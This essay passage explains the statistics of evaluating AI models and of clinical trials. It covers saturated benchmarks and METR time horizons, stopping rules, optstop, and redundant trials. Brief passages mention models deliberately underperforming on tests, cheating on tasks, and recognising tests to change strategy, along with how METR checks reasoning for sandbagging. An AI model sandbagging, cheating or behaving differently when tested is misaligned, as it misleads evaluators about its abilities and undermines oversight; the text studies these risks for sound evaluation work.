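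Kaur's most important open question is how well adaptive testing works for rare harms. If testers who learn from each answer could find them much faster than testers using a fixed list, the boundary would move. Kaur suspects, but has not proved, that the bound would instead become tighter, because a model that recognised the test could follow one strategy throughout.

Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two common lists of test prompts with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. A clean result on these lists is therefore poor evidence about ordinary use. The comparison does not show that the lists differ from real attacks, because most users are not trying to cause harm.

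### One success and many failures

The calculations above concern how often a model does something harmful. Whether it can do a particular thing at all is a separate question, for which a single success is much stronger evidence than a failure.

Suppose a procedure wrongly reports success on 5% of models that lack an ability. A reproduced success is then up to 20 times as likely from a model that has the ability as from one that lacks it. If even a capable model would rarely succeed, a failure is almost as likely from either model, so it barely reduces the chance that the ability exists. GPT-4 Turbo's poor first result on the memory flaws was therefore only weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

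A success still needs checking, because the model may have cheated or the scoring may be wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff search for suspicious successes both automatically and by hand, and that several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. Later failures by other testers cannot undo a success that has passed this kind of check, and can only show that the ability is hard to bring out.

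When a model fails a test, testers have to rule out poor tools, too little computing time and deliberate underperformance as causes. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be holding back on purpose (*Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence in the measurements. Such checks make a low score more informative, but they depend on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to what it is doing.

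When the question is how often a model gives harmful answers, a success can lose its advantage. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a dangerous model would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts and a safe one between two and three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either, so it favours the safer model, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.15. Kaur calculates that for a list of this length, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the dangerous rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker below it. One harmful answer can therefore prove that a model is able to produce such answers while suggesting that it rarely does.

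### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a quiz on subjects from history to international law, is a typical case. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The scores are flat because of this limit in the quiz, and they do not show that models have stopped learning.

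METR's best-known test saturates in a different way. METR times human experts on software tasks, then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes the experts. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. This measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works on it.

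To find that point, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. When a model completes many of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where its ability ends. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the scale. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

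Faulty tasks can make the result completely uninformative. METR (2026) considered measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, which would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If errors in the tasks kept every score at or below 98%, METR would estimate this length as zero for every model, however capable.

METR tried to keep its test hard enough for newer models. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and METR (2026) counted 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. In its progress report for that winter, METR already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

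How this affects a decision depends on where the threshold lies. If a policy required safeguards once a model's horizon passed four hours, the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would be above it and nobody would need a better test. If the threshold were 40 hours, the interval would include values on both sides of it. A saturated test can also still correct a forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she had found the new estimate too noisy to take literally but still concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

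METR has since released longer tasks, and published results from them on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well over twice the old 16-hour limit, so it would have been a serious mistake to read the wide intervals of the spring as a sign that progress was levelling off.

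Replacing the test took time and made some of its measurements weaker. METR (2025) was already building longer tasks a year before the November results. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to find someone willing to spend a month on it. Faisal notes that the human times for the new set of tasks are mostly estimates.

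In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data are therefore a fairly good guide to how fast models are improving, but a poor guide to whether a particular model has passed 40 hours. METR may also have hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for.

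The open-ended tasks have the opposite problem, because models still do badly on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, and METR called it "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. These tasks can still measure plenty of improvement, but METR has only a few of them, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will get better at them.

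### When a high score is inconclusive

A near-perfect score shows that a model can do the tasks in a test, which may be only a small part of what an attacker would have to do. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, but that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells more realistic attack exercises, so it benefits from this view, but the older benchmarks did mostly use isolated, staged problems.

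Anthropic reached a similar judgement about influence campaigns, which are organised efforts to sway public opinion. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 classed a saturated result on this threat as inconclusive. The label is useful because a saturated score gives no reason to think that the model lacks the ability, but does not prove that a real campaign would work. A campaign's success depends on factors that a test of the model alone may leave out, such as whether the accounts survive a platform's checks and whether anyone believes the messages.

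### Telling the two cases apart

Evaluators can start by writing down their current conclusion and the level of risk at which they would change it. They then estimate how often dangerous and safe models would get the most reassuring and the most alarming scores the test could produce. If either score would move their estimate of the risk across that level, the test can still affect the decision, and it is worth running if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds its cost. If neither score would, they should stop running the test, even if they think the question is still open.

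They should then repeat the exercise for the other tests they could feasibly run, including longer tasks, better elicitation, expert attacks and uplift trials. In the second row of the table above, 520 clean prompts lower the risk only from 60% to 54%, so that list cannot change the decision. But 5,202 prompts could, and so could two independent expert attacks of the 90-and-10 kind if both failed. The question is therefore still open. The team should report the old result as inconclusive and work out whether one of the better tests is worth the resources it would take.

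If no feasible test could change the conclusion, more measurement cannot help with this decision. The team should record which of two reasons applies. The evidence may already be so strong that no plausible result would outweigh it, or the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect. In the second case, Kaur recommends that developers say so openly and state what other evidence they are relying on. A developer who puts such a risk at 60% will keep the safeguards, while one who puts it at 5% will leave them out based on a prior that no available test can check. Outsiders should therefore be able to see where the 5% came from.

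## Rules for ending a single study early

Once evaluators have chosen a test that could change a decision, they still have to decide how long to run it. Results usually arrive gradually, and if the early ones point clearly in one direction, continuing may seem wasteful or even wrong. Clinical researchers face the same problem with patients' lives at stake, and since the 1970s they have developed rules for deciding when to stop.

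SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), from a University of Washington statistics course, introduces the problem through the example of ACTG 076, a trial testing whether the drug AZT could keep pregnant women with HIV from passing the virus to their babies. The researchers planned to follow 636 mothers and their babies. When they had results for 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. Continuing the trial would leave more babies infected if the drug worked, but stopping would lead doctors to prescribe a useless drug if the difference was due to chance.

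### Why repeated looks mislead

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are equally good. That figure is correct only if researchers test the data once. If they test at several points and stop at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced tests, the risk of a false positive rises to about 14%. It is less than 25% because each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Ten tests raise it to 19%, and researchers who kept testing forever would be certain to find a difference eventually.

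*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. Researchers had looked at interim results in 33 of them, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they checked an uplift trial every week with no stopping rule and stopped when the result looked convincing.

### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

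The simplest correction is to demand stronger evidence at every look. Pocock calculated how strong it has to be to keep the overall risk at 5%. For five looks, researchers should stop only if the p-value is below 0.0158. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments are equally good.)

Pocock applied this to a real trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, with a look after about every 25 patients. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 21% of patients on one combination and 45% on the other. By the third look, the two rates were almost equal, at 45% and 47%. At the fifth, they were 34% and 53%, with a p-value of about 0.04. That p-value would have been significant in a single test at the end, but it missed the stricter threshold, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

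Pocock's boundary is as strict at the last look as at the first, so a trial needs more patients to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. SISCER notes that Pocock later recommended against it. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, published in 1979, is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. This suits trials because early results swing widely and staff may still be learning the procedures.

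Both boundaries use the z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of its random variation). A single test at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.96. For five looks, the boundaries are:

| Look | Pocock z-score | Pocock p-value | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | O'Brien-Fleming p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
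| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

With five planned looks, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold for the z-score at look i is 4.56 divided by the square root of i. The square root appears because the rule treats the evidence as a running total and requires the same total at every look. An older rule, Haybittle-Peto, requires a p-value below 0.001 at every early look and almost the ordinary threshold at the last. Under that rule, a treatment could fail at the fourth look, do slightly worse than the control afterwards, and still pass at the fifth. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold falls as steeply as it can without allowing this.

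The AZT result had a z-score of 4.03 a little over halfway through the trial, well past both boundaries at that point. The lymphoma trial's final z-score was 2.06, so it would have failed Pocock's rule but just passed O'Brien and Fleming's. Researchers therefore have to choose the rule before they see the data, or they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want.

### Spending the error allowance over time

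These boundaries require researchers to fix the number and spacing of looks in advance, but committees meet when their members are free and patients join at unpredictable rates. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its allowance for false positives. Let t be the fraction of the planned information that has arrived, α (alpha) the total allowance, and α\*(t) the part researchers may have spent by then. One common choice, which closely resembles O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, is:

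α\*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(c / √t)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If researchers test only for benefit, with a total allowance of 2.5%, c is 2.24.

In SISCER's example, a trial ends after 200 deaths. If researchers first look after 58 deaths, or 29% of the total (t = 0.29), the formula lets them spend only 0.003% of false-positive risk, which sets the boundary at a z-score of 4.00. If they look again after 110 deaths, they can have spent 0.25% in total, and the boundary falls to 2.81. At the end they spend the rest, with a boundary of 1.97. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives a different function, which approximates Pocock's boundary and would spend 1% at the first look.

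The looks can come at any time, as long as the results so far do not influence the timing. If researchers add a look because the data seem exciting, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Stopping because success has become unlikely

Researchers may also stop a trial for futility, when it no longer seems likely to show a benefit. They usually judge this by conditional power, the probability that the final result will be significant given the data so far. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula:

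Conditional power = Φ( [z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t) )

The first term, z√t, is the evidence collected so far, and the second, θ(1 − t), is what researchers expect the rest of the trial to add. Theta (θ) is the z-score they would expect from the whole trial, given some assumption about how well the treatment works.

Suppose a trial has an 85% chance of detecting the effect its designers hoped for, which makes θ equal to 3. Halfway through, the treatment is only slightly ahead, with a z-score of 0.3. This contributes 0.3 × √0.5 = 0.21 to the final z-score. If the treatment works as well as the designers hoped, the second half should add 1.5, for a final z-score of about 1.71. That is below 1.96, but random variation in the second half still gives a 36% chance of success. If the true effect is only as large as the first half suggests, the second half should add just another 0.21, and the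 chance of success is about 1%.

Many trials stop for futility when conditional power falls below 20%, so this one would continue under the designers' assumption and stop under the current trend. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues strongly prefer the designers' assumption, because an early trend is mostly noise. In a trial designed to miss a real effect 10% of the time, stopping whenever conditional power under the current trend fell below 20% would raise that rate to 15% with two looks and 31% with six. Under the designers' assumption, the rate could never exceed 12.5%, however often researchers looked. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* is more favourable to the current trend and suggests considering it once about 30% of participants have results. That may be reasonable for a single look, but it is risky with repeated looks.

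In March 2011, the monitoring board for LUME-Lung 2, a trial of a lung cancer drug, recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. Conditional power was 10% on the current trend, but would have been 62% on the designers' assumption. When researchers analysed the data the next year, patients on the drug had gone significantly longer before their disease got worse or they died. A change in measurement may partly explain the reversal, since the board had used the treating doctors' assessments and the later analysis used a central review.

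Before stopping a study for futility, researchers should also ask whether a negative result would be informative. In ACTIV-4B, a trial of blood-thinning treatments for COVID-19 outpatients, only five of 558 patients had died, had a clot or had another of the events being counted. Researchers stopped the trial because they could not learn whether the treatments worked. By contrast, in a trial of more than 5,000 people, the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX prevented only an estimated 6% of infections, which Ortega‐Villa and colleagues treat as a reliable finding that the vaccine does not work. An uplift trial has the same problem as ACTIV-4B if almost nobody completes the task, with or without the model. Ending it may save money, but it does not show that the model is safe.

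### Who decides

In a large trial, the interim results usually go to a data monitoring committee of three to nine outside experts rather than to the people running the study. The committee typically includes doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and it meets once or twice a year. It recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor, who pays for the trial, formally decides. According to SISCER, sponsors almost always accept the recommendation.

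This arrangement exists partly because doctors who hear that one treatment is ahead may stop enrolling patients or judge patients' progress differently, even if the lead is due only to chance. Pocock therefore recommended some secrecy about interim results.

Another reason is the sponsor's conflict of interest. A drug company that stops a trial at the first impressive result saves money and can seek approval sooner. Ending a disappointing trial early may also spare it an embarrassing result. AI developers who judge their own models have a similar conflict. With a committee of outside experts, the sponsor still has the conflict and the last word, but others can see when it overrules the committee. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks researchers to say why a trial stopped, who made the decision and what part the funder played.

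### Stopping for harm

Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a study for harm than to stop it for benefit. One reason is that participants volunteered for a treatment that might help them, and the committee has a duty to protect them when the treatment starts to look dangerous. Another is that if a new drug is not yet in use and the early results look bad, doctors will not start using it, whether it is harmful or merely useless. Continuing the study to find out which would expose more patients to possible harm without changing anyone's decision.

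Wrongly stopping a trial for harm also hurts patients less than wrongly stopping one for benefit. A committee that stops for harm if the z-score passes 1.96 in the harmful direction at any of five looks would wrongly stop about 7% of trials of drugs that have no effect, but patients lose little when researchers abandon a useless drug. A false alarm is less likely for a drug that works.

The argument fails when doctors already use the treatment. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors were giving certain drugs to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues write that only strong evidence could convince these doctors that the drugs were harmful. More data on harm was worth collecting because it could change what doctors did.

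If safeguards are cheap, an AI developer may end an uplift trial after a moderately worrying result and install them. The developer should need much stronger evidence to remove safeguards that are already in place.

### Why early stopping exaggerates results

A stopping boundary limits how often researchers announce an effect that doesn't exist, but it does not make their estimate of the effect accurate. A trial is more likely to cross the boundary when chance has inflated its result, so trials that stop early tend to overestimate the effect.

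In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler, Briel and colleagues tried to measure the exaggeration. They matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that had not, covering 63 medical questions. The reviewers who judged whether two trials addressed the same question could not see the results. For each question, Bassler and colleagues divided the relative risk in the trials that stopped early by the relative risk in the others. Relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so a ratio below 1 meant that the trials that stopped early showed a larger benefit.

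On average, the relative risk in trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the other trials. If the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, trials stopped early would typically show a cut of 43%. If the other trials found no benefit, trials stopped early would typically show a cut of 29%. In 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that did not stop early showed no significant benefit when pooled.

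The gap was much larger in trials with few outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 for truncated trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap once the researchers accounted for the number of events. They recommended that stopping rules require a large number of events.

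Several statisticians replied that the comparison was biased. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) pointed out that Bassler and colleagues had sorted trials by their results. Suppose ten trials test the same treatment, and the three with the most impressive early results stop early. Those three will show a larger effect than the other seven, even if all ten together give the right answer. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that leaving out the trials that stopped early makes the remaining average too low, so reviewers should pool all the trials.

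This is a strong objection to the figure of 0.71. Bassler and colleagues had also compared the truncated trials with all trials, including the truncated ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. They argued that the best estimate lay somewhere from 0.71 to 0.85. The comparison with all trials has the opposite problem, because including the truncated trials moves the average closer to their results. The true size of the exaggeration is therefore uncertain, but critics such as Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that it exists. They said that statisticians can adjust for it and that it is a poor reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment when lives are at stake.

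An evaluation team that stops an uplift trial early may therefore have good grounds to install safeguards but a poor estimate of how much the model helps. Anyone who uses that estimate to predict the number of attacks should first adjust it downwards, especially if few participants succeeded.

### optstop: stopping when an estimate is precise

Most automated tests of AI models run a fixed number of trials, each one attempt by the model at one task. A test with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each runs all 2,000 trials, even if the score has barely changed since the first few hundred. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free tool that ends such tests early. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of the most advanced models now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the small pieces of text models process). Running fewer trials on easy questions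 could leave more tokens for longer attempts at hard ones.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works. The tool makes decisions at two levels. It can stop repeating one task when the model's success rate on that task is clear, and it can end a whole group of tasks when the average success rate is clear. For tests that the model either passes or fails, it estimates the average with a hierarchical model:

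ηᵢ = μ + σzᵢ

θᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηᵢ))

sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

In the last line, the number of successes on task i, sᵢ, depends on the number of attempts, nᵢ, and the model's chance of success at each attempt, θᵢ. The first two lines link the tasks. The group has a typical level μ (mu), tasks vary around it by an amount σ (sigma), and zᵢ is how far task i lies above or below it. The second line converts the result into the probability θᵢ. Because the tasks share μ and σ, the estimate for a task with only two attempts also draws on the other tasks' results, while the estimate for a task with many attempts depends mostly on its own.

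After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true average with 97% probability if the model's assumptions are right. Under the precision rule, it stops testing when this interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen, such as five percentage points. The stabilisation rule is a fallback for noisy tests. The tool fits a line through the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat, since more trials would then narrow the interval very little.

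Unlike a trial that stops at a significant result, optstop does not wait for a high or low score, but the score can still affect when it stops. The interval also narrows quickly when a model fails almost every time, so a run of failures could end the test before the model's first success. To guard against this, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. An evaluator who asked for five percentage points would need an interval narrower than one. The criterion for a flat line also becomes five times stricter.

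Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. The tests used public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. In each setting, Pilditch ran the full test of about 2,000 trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%. For example, GPT-4o's run on a set of hard science questions would have ended after 815 of 1,980 trials. On average, the shortened runs gave scores within 0.6 percentage points of the full ones, and the largest difference was 2.2 points.

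### What the optstop tests leave open

These large savings make a good case for using optstop to measure ordinary performance, but they provide very little evidence about using it to measure dangerous abilities that a model shows only rarely. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the extra caution for rates below 1% never applied.

Pilditch tested the extra caution separately, on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, the tool continued for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, in this experiment the caution applied to any estimate below 10%, while the released version applies it only below 1%. The 2.7% estimate is above that limit, so with the standard settings the tool might have stopped at 120 trials anyway.

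As with a fixed list of prompts, even the full test may be too short to catch a very rare success. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success on each independent attempt has a 14% chance of failing all 2,000. The tool also cannot properly estimate a rate that low because, to keep its calculations stable, it sets the minimum chance of success on any pass-or-fail task at 0.25%, or one in 400.

Stopping a study based on an average can also miss a single dangerous success. In the quickest of the nine settings, optstop would have stopped after 54 trials, so the model would have attempted at most 54 of the 200 tasks. That is acceptable for estimating an average writing score. But if the 200 tasks were steps in making a weapon, and the model could do just one that nobody had thought it could, stopping there would miss that task at least 73% of the time. Evaluators looking for a single dangerous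 success should require a minimum number of attempts at every task, or not apply the rule to whole groups of tasks.

### A precise estimate may not settle the decision

As with METR's time horizons, a decision depends on which side of a threshold the interval lies, but optstop's stopping rule uses only the interval's width. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model succeeds on more than 10% of tasks. The tool would continue with an interval from 40% to 60%, although the decision was already clear, and would stop with one from 8% to 12%, although it was still open.

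Pilditch distinguishes between rules for stopping a study when the estimate is precise and rules for stopping when the evidence favours one conclusion over another. The first kind suits people who want to describe a model's performance, and the second suits a developer checking a model against a threshold. A developer who uses the second kind should choose the rule before the run and expect the final estimate to be somewhat exaggerated.

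Evaluators cannot use either kind of rule to decide whether a question is worth studying. The developer in the earlier example, with a prior of 95%, would keep the safeguards whatever the test showed, so even if optstop saved 97% of the test, the remaining 3% would be wasted. Similarly, a monitoring committee can end one trial at the right moment, but it cannot stop other researchers from starting another trial of the same treatment.

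## Trials that continued after the answer was known

No committee oversees all the trials of a treatment. Each trial has its own funder and staff, and researchers who start a new one may not know what the earlier ones found. They can therefore enroll patients to answer a question that the earlier trials, taken together, have already answered.

### Pooling the results after each trial

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. Write yᵢ for the result of trial i and sᵢ for its standard error. In the simplest version, each trial gets a weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so more precise trials count for more, and the pooled estimate and its standard error are:

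Estimate = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

Standard error = 1 / √(Σwᵢ)

In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add trials in date order and recalculate the pooled estimate after each one. The first few trials can change the estimate substantially. Once the earlier trials carry 95% of the total weight, a new trial moves the estimate by only 5% of the gap between its result and the old estimate. After that, more trials mainly narrow the confidence interval, and halving its width takes four times the total weight.

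Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, recalculated the pooled result after each new trial for 15 heart attack treatments. One was streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, tested in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, the pooled results of eight trials with 2,432 patients showed a statistically significant 26% reduction in the odds of death (confidence interval 8% to 41%). Another 25 trials then enrolled 34,542 patients, 93% of the total, and hardly changed the estimate.

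By 1977 the pooled benefit of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks was highly significant, but experts did not widely recommend them for another ten years, according to *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995). Far more people have heart attacks than join trials, so this delay probably did more harm than the extra trials.

### The case for the two largest trials

Two trials account for 84% of the patients who enrolled after 1973. The Italian trial GISSI, published in 1986, had 11,712 patients, and the international trial ISIS-2, published in 1988, had 17,187. Egger and Davey Smith write that widespread recommendations for the drug came after these two trials had confirmed its effect. A trial that leads doctors to adopt a life-saving drug is valuable even if someone who had already pooled the earlier results would learn very little from it.

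The two trials also measured the benefit more precisely. If 190 of every 1,000 patients would die without streptokinase, the range from 1973 means that the drug would save between 12 and 68 of them. GISSI's range of 10% to 28% fewer deaths narrows that to between 19 and 53. The narrower range is useful because the drug can cause dangerous bleeding. Patients in ISIS-2 received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, so the trial also measured the effect of combining the drugs. Each drug alone cut the odds of death from heart and vascular disease by about a quarter, and the two together cut them by 42%.

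A more basic objection to the 1973 date is that the early trials may have been too poor to pool. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, point out that some trials compared the drug with a placebo and others with heparin (a blood thinner), glucose or nothing at all. Some counted deaths after three weeks and others after six months. Before GISSI and ISIS-2, the only large placebo trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug was ISAM, with 1,747 patients. GISSI and ISIS-2 were larger, and both started before ISAM's results came out. Boesen and Gluud conclude that GISSI and ISIS-2 were justified.

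This is a good argument because a narrow confidence interval rules out only random error. If all the trials share a fault, pooling them gives a precise but wrong answer. The early streptokinase estimate turned out to be about right, but researchers could not be sure of that until they had run better trials.

But researchers can almost always find a fault in earlier trials. Boesen and Gluud describe an analysis of tranexamic acid, another drug that reduces surgical bleeding, in which all 128 trials together gave a conclusive answer but the two with plans and main outcomes registered in advance did not come close. In *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, Ker and Roberts considered three reasons that might justify a trial that looks redundant: the earlier trials may be biased, their result may be due to chance, or it may not apply to other patients.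 Researchers who give one of these reasons should show that their new trial is designed to address that problem. The clearest waste was among the streptokinase trials after 1973, other than GISSI and ISIS-2. These averaged about 245 patients each, and most were probably too small to correct the faults of the earlier trials or to persuade anyone who doubted those trials.

### Sixty-four trials of aprotinin

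Surgeons used aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart operations. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues published a cumulative meta-analysis of 64 trials that had compared it with a placebo or no treatment. After about the twelfth trial, it was clear that the drug reduced the number of patients who needed a blood transfusion. Researchers ran some 50 more trials, in which patients in the control groups needed transfusions that aprotinin could have prevented.

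Fergusson and colleagues also checked which earlier trials each report cited, and Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* summarises what they found. Between 1987 and 2002, the share of relevant earlier reports that researchers cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. The largest trial was 28 times the size of the typical one, yet only 7 of the 44 reports that came after it mentioned it. None cited the systematic reviews published in 1994 and 1997. (In a systematic review, researchers search for every study of a question by a stated method and assess them together.)

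The falling share of earlier trials cited is weak evidence that researchers did not know about them, since few authors would cite 50 similar studies one by one. The failure to cite reviews is stronger evidence, because a single review would have covered most of those studies.

### What the 64 trials left open

Tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid also reduce bleeding, so surgeons choosing among the three drugs needed to know whether patients were more likely to die with aprotinin than with the alternatives. The placebo trials could not show this. In their pooled results, the relative risk of death with aprotinin was 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.40, so even compared with a placebo the drug might have raised deaths by 40%. By 2005, twenty trials had compared aprotinin directly with the alternatives, but reviewers judged that they still had too little data to recommend one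 drug over another.

Small trials are bad at detecting differences in deaths. If 6% of patients die with one drug and 4% with another, a trial with 50 patients in each group would have, on average, three deaths in one and two in the other. Researchers would need about 5,000 patients in total to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Much smaller trials can detect differences in transfusions because many more patients need one.

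The Canadian trial BART, published in 2008, finally made the comparison on a larger scale. Researchers randomly assigned 2,468 high-risk heart surgery patients to aprotinin, tranexamic acid or aminocaproic acid. The main analysis included 2,331 of them, of whom 781 were in the aprotinin group, according to Health Imaging's *Trasylol caused thousands of deaths that could have been avoided* (Trasylol was aprotinin's brand name). In October 2007 the trial's monitoring board advised the researchers to stop giving patients aprotinin, and they ended the trial early. Within 30 days, 6.0% of the aprotinin patients had died, compared with 3.9% on tranexamic acid and 4.0% on aminocaproic acid. Massive bleeding was somewhat less common with aprotinin, at 9.5% against 12.1%, although that difference could have been due to chance. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the drug. Paul Hébert, one of the BART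 researchers, said doctors could have had the answer ten years earlier.

Early trials had established that aprotinin reduces bleeding, but not whether it kills more patients than the alternatives. Another small placebo trial of bleeding could not have answered that question, however well researchers ran it. An AI evaluation team would make the same mistake if it kept testing each new model's knowledge of virology while nobody tested whether the safeguards stop a determined user.

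BART did not settle the second question either. It stopped early with only about 108 deaths, and trials that stop early with so few events tend to overestimate effects. The confidence interval for the increase in deaths ran from 6% to 120%. In 2009 Henry, Carless and colleagues added BART to an earlier review and found that the risk of death was generally higher with aprotinin than with the alternatives.

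In February 2012, however, the European Medicines Agency called BART's results unreliable and recommended letting companies sell the drug again for a narrower group of bypass patients at high risk of major blood loss. The agency objected that the use of blood thinners had differed between the groups, that those medicines had been monitored inappropriately, and that the first analysis had left some patients out. It also said other studies had not replicated the results. The BART researchers rejected these criticisms. They had no outcome data for 30 of the 137 omitted patients, but showed that adding back the other 107 changed the result only slightly. They said regulators should require a second large trial.

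Instead, the agency required a registry of patients who received aprotinin. The registry showed no safety signals, according to *Half-Dose versus Full Dose of Aprotinin in Cardiac Surgery*. This is only modest reassurance, because the registry included only patients who took aprotinin and so could not show whether they would have done better on another drug. A 2026 review, *Effectiveness and safety of antifibrinolytic agents in off-pump coronary artery bypass grafting*, still cites BART's finding on deaths as the main reason for limiting aprotinin's use.

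### When a new trial is ethical

Researchers should randomly assign patients to treatments only while experts have no consensus on which treatment is better. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman called this condition clinical equipoise. A doctor with a hunch about which treatment is better may still enrol patients, as long as the wider expert community is undecided. Mann and Djulbegovic apply the rule to the choice of comparison treatment in *Choosing a control intervention for a randomised clinical trial*. Early trials of aprotinin should have ended equipoise about whether it reduced bleeding more than a placebo, but how it compared with tranexamic acid remained an open question. The ethical rule and the value of information therefore both favoured a trial comparing aprotinin with tranexamic acid.

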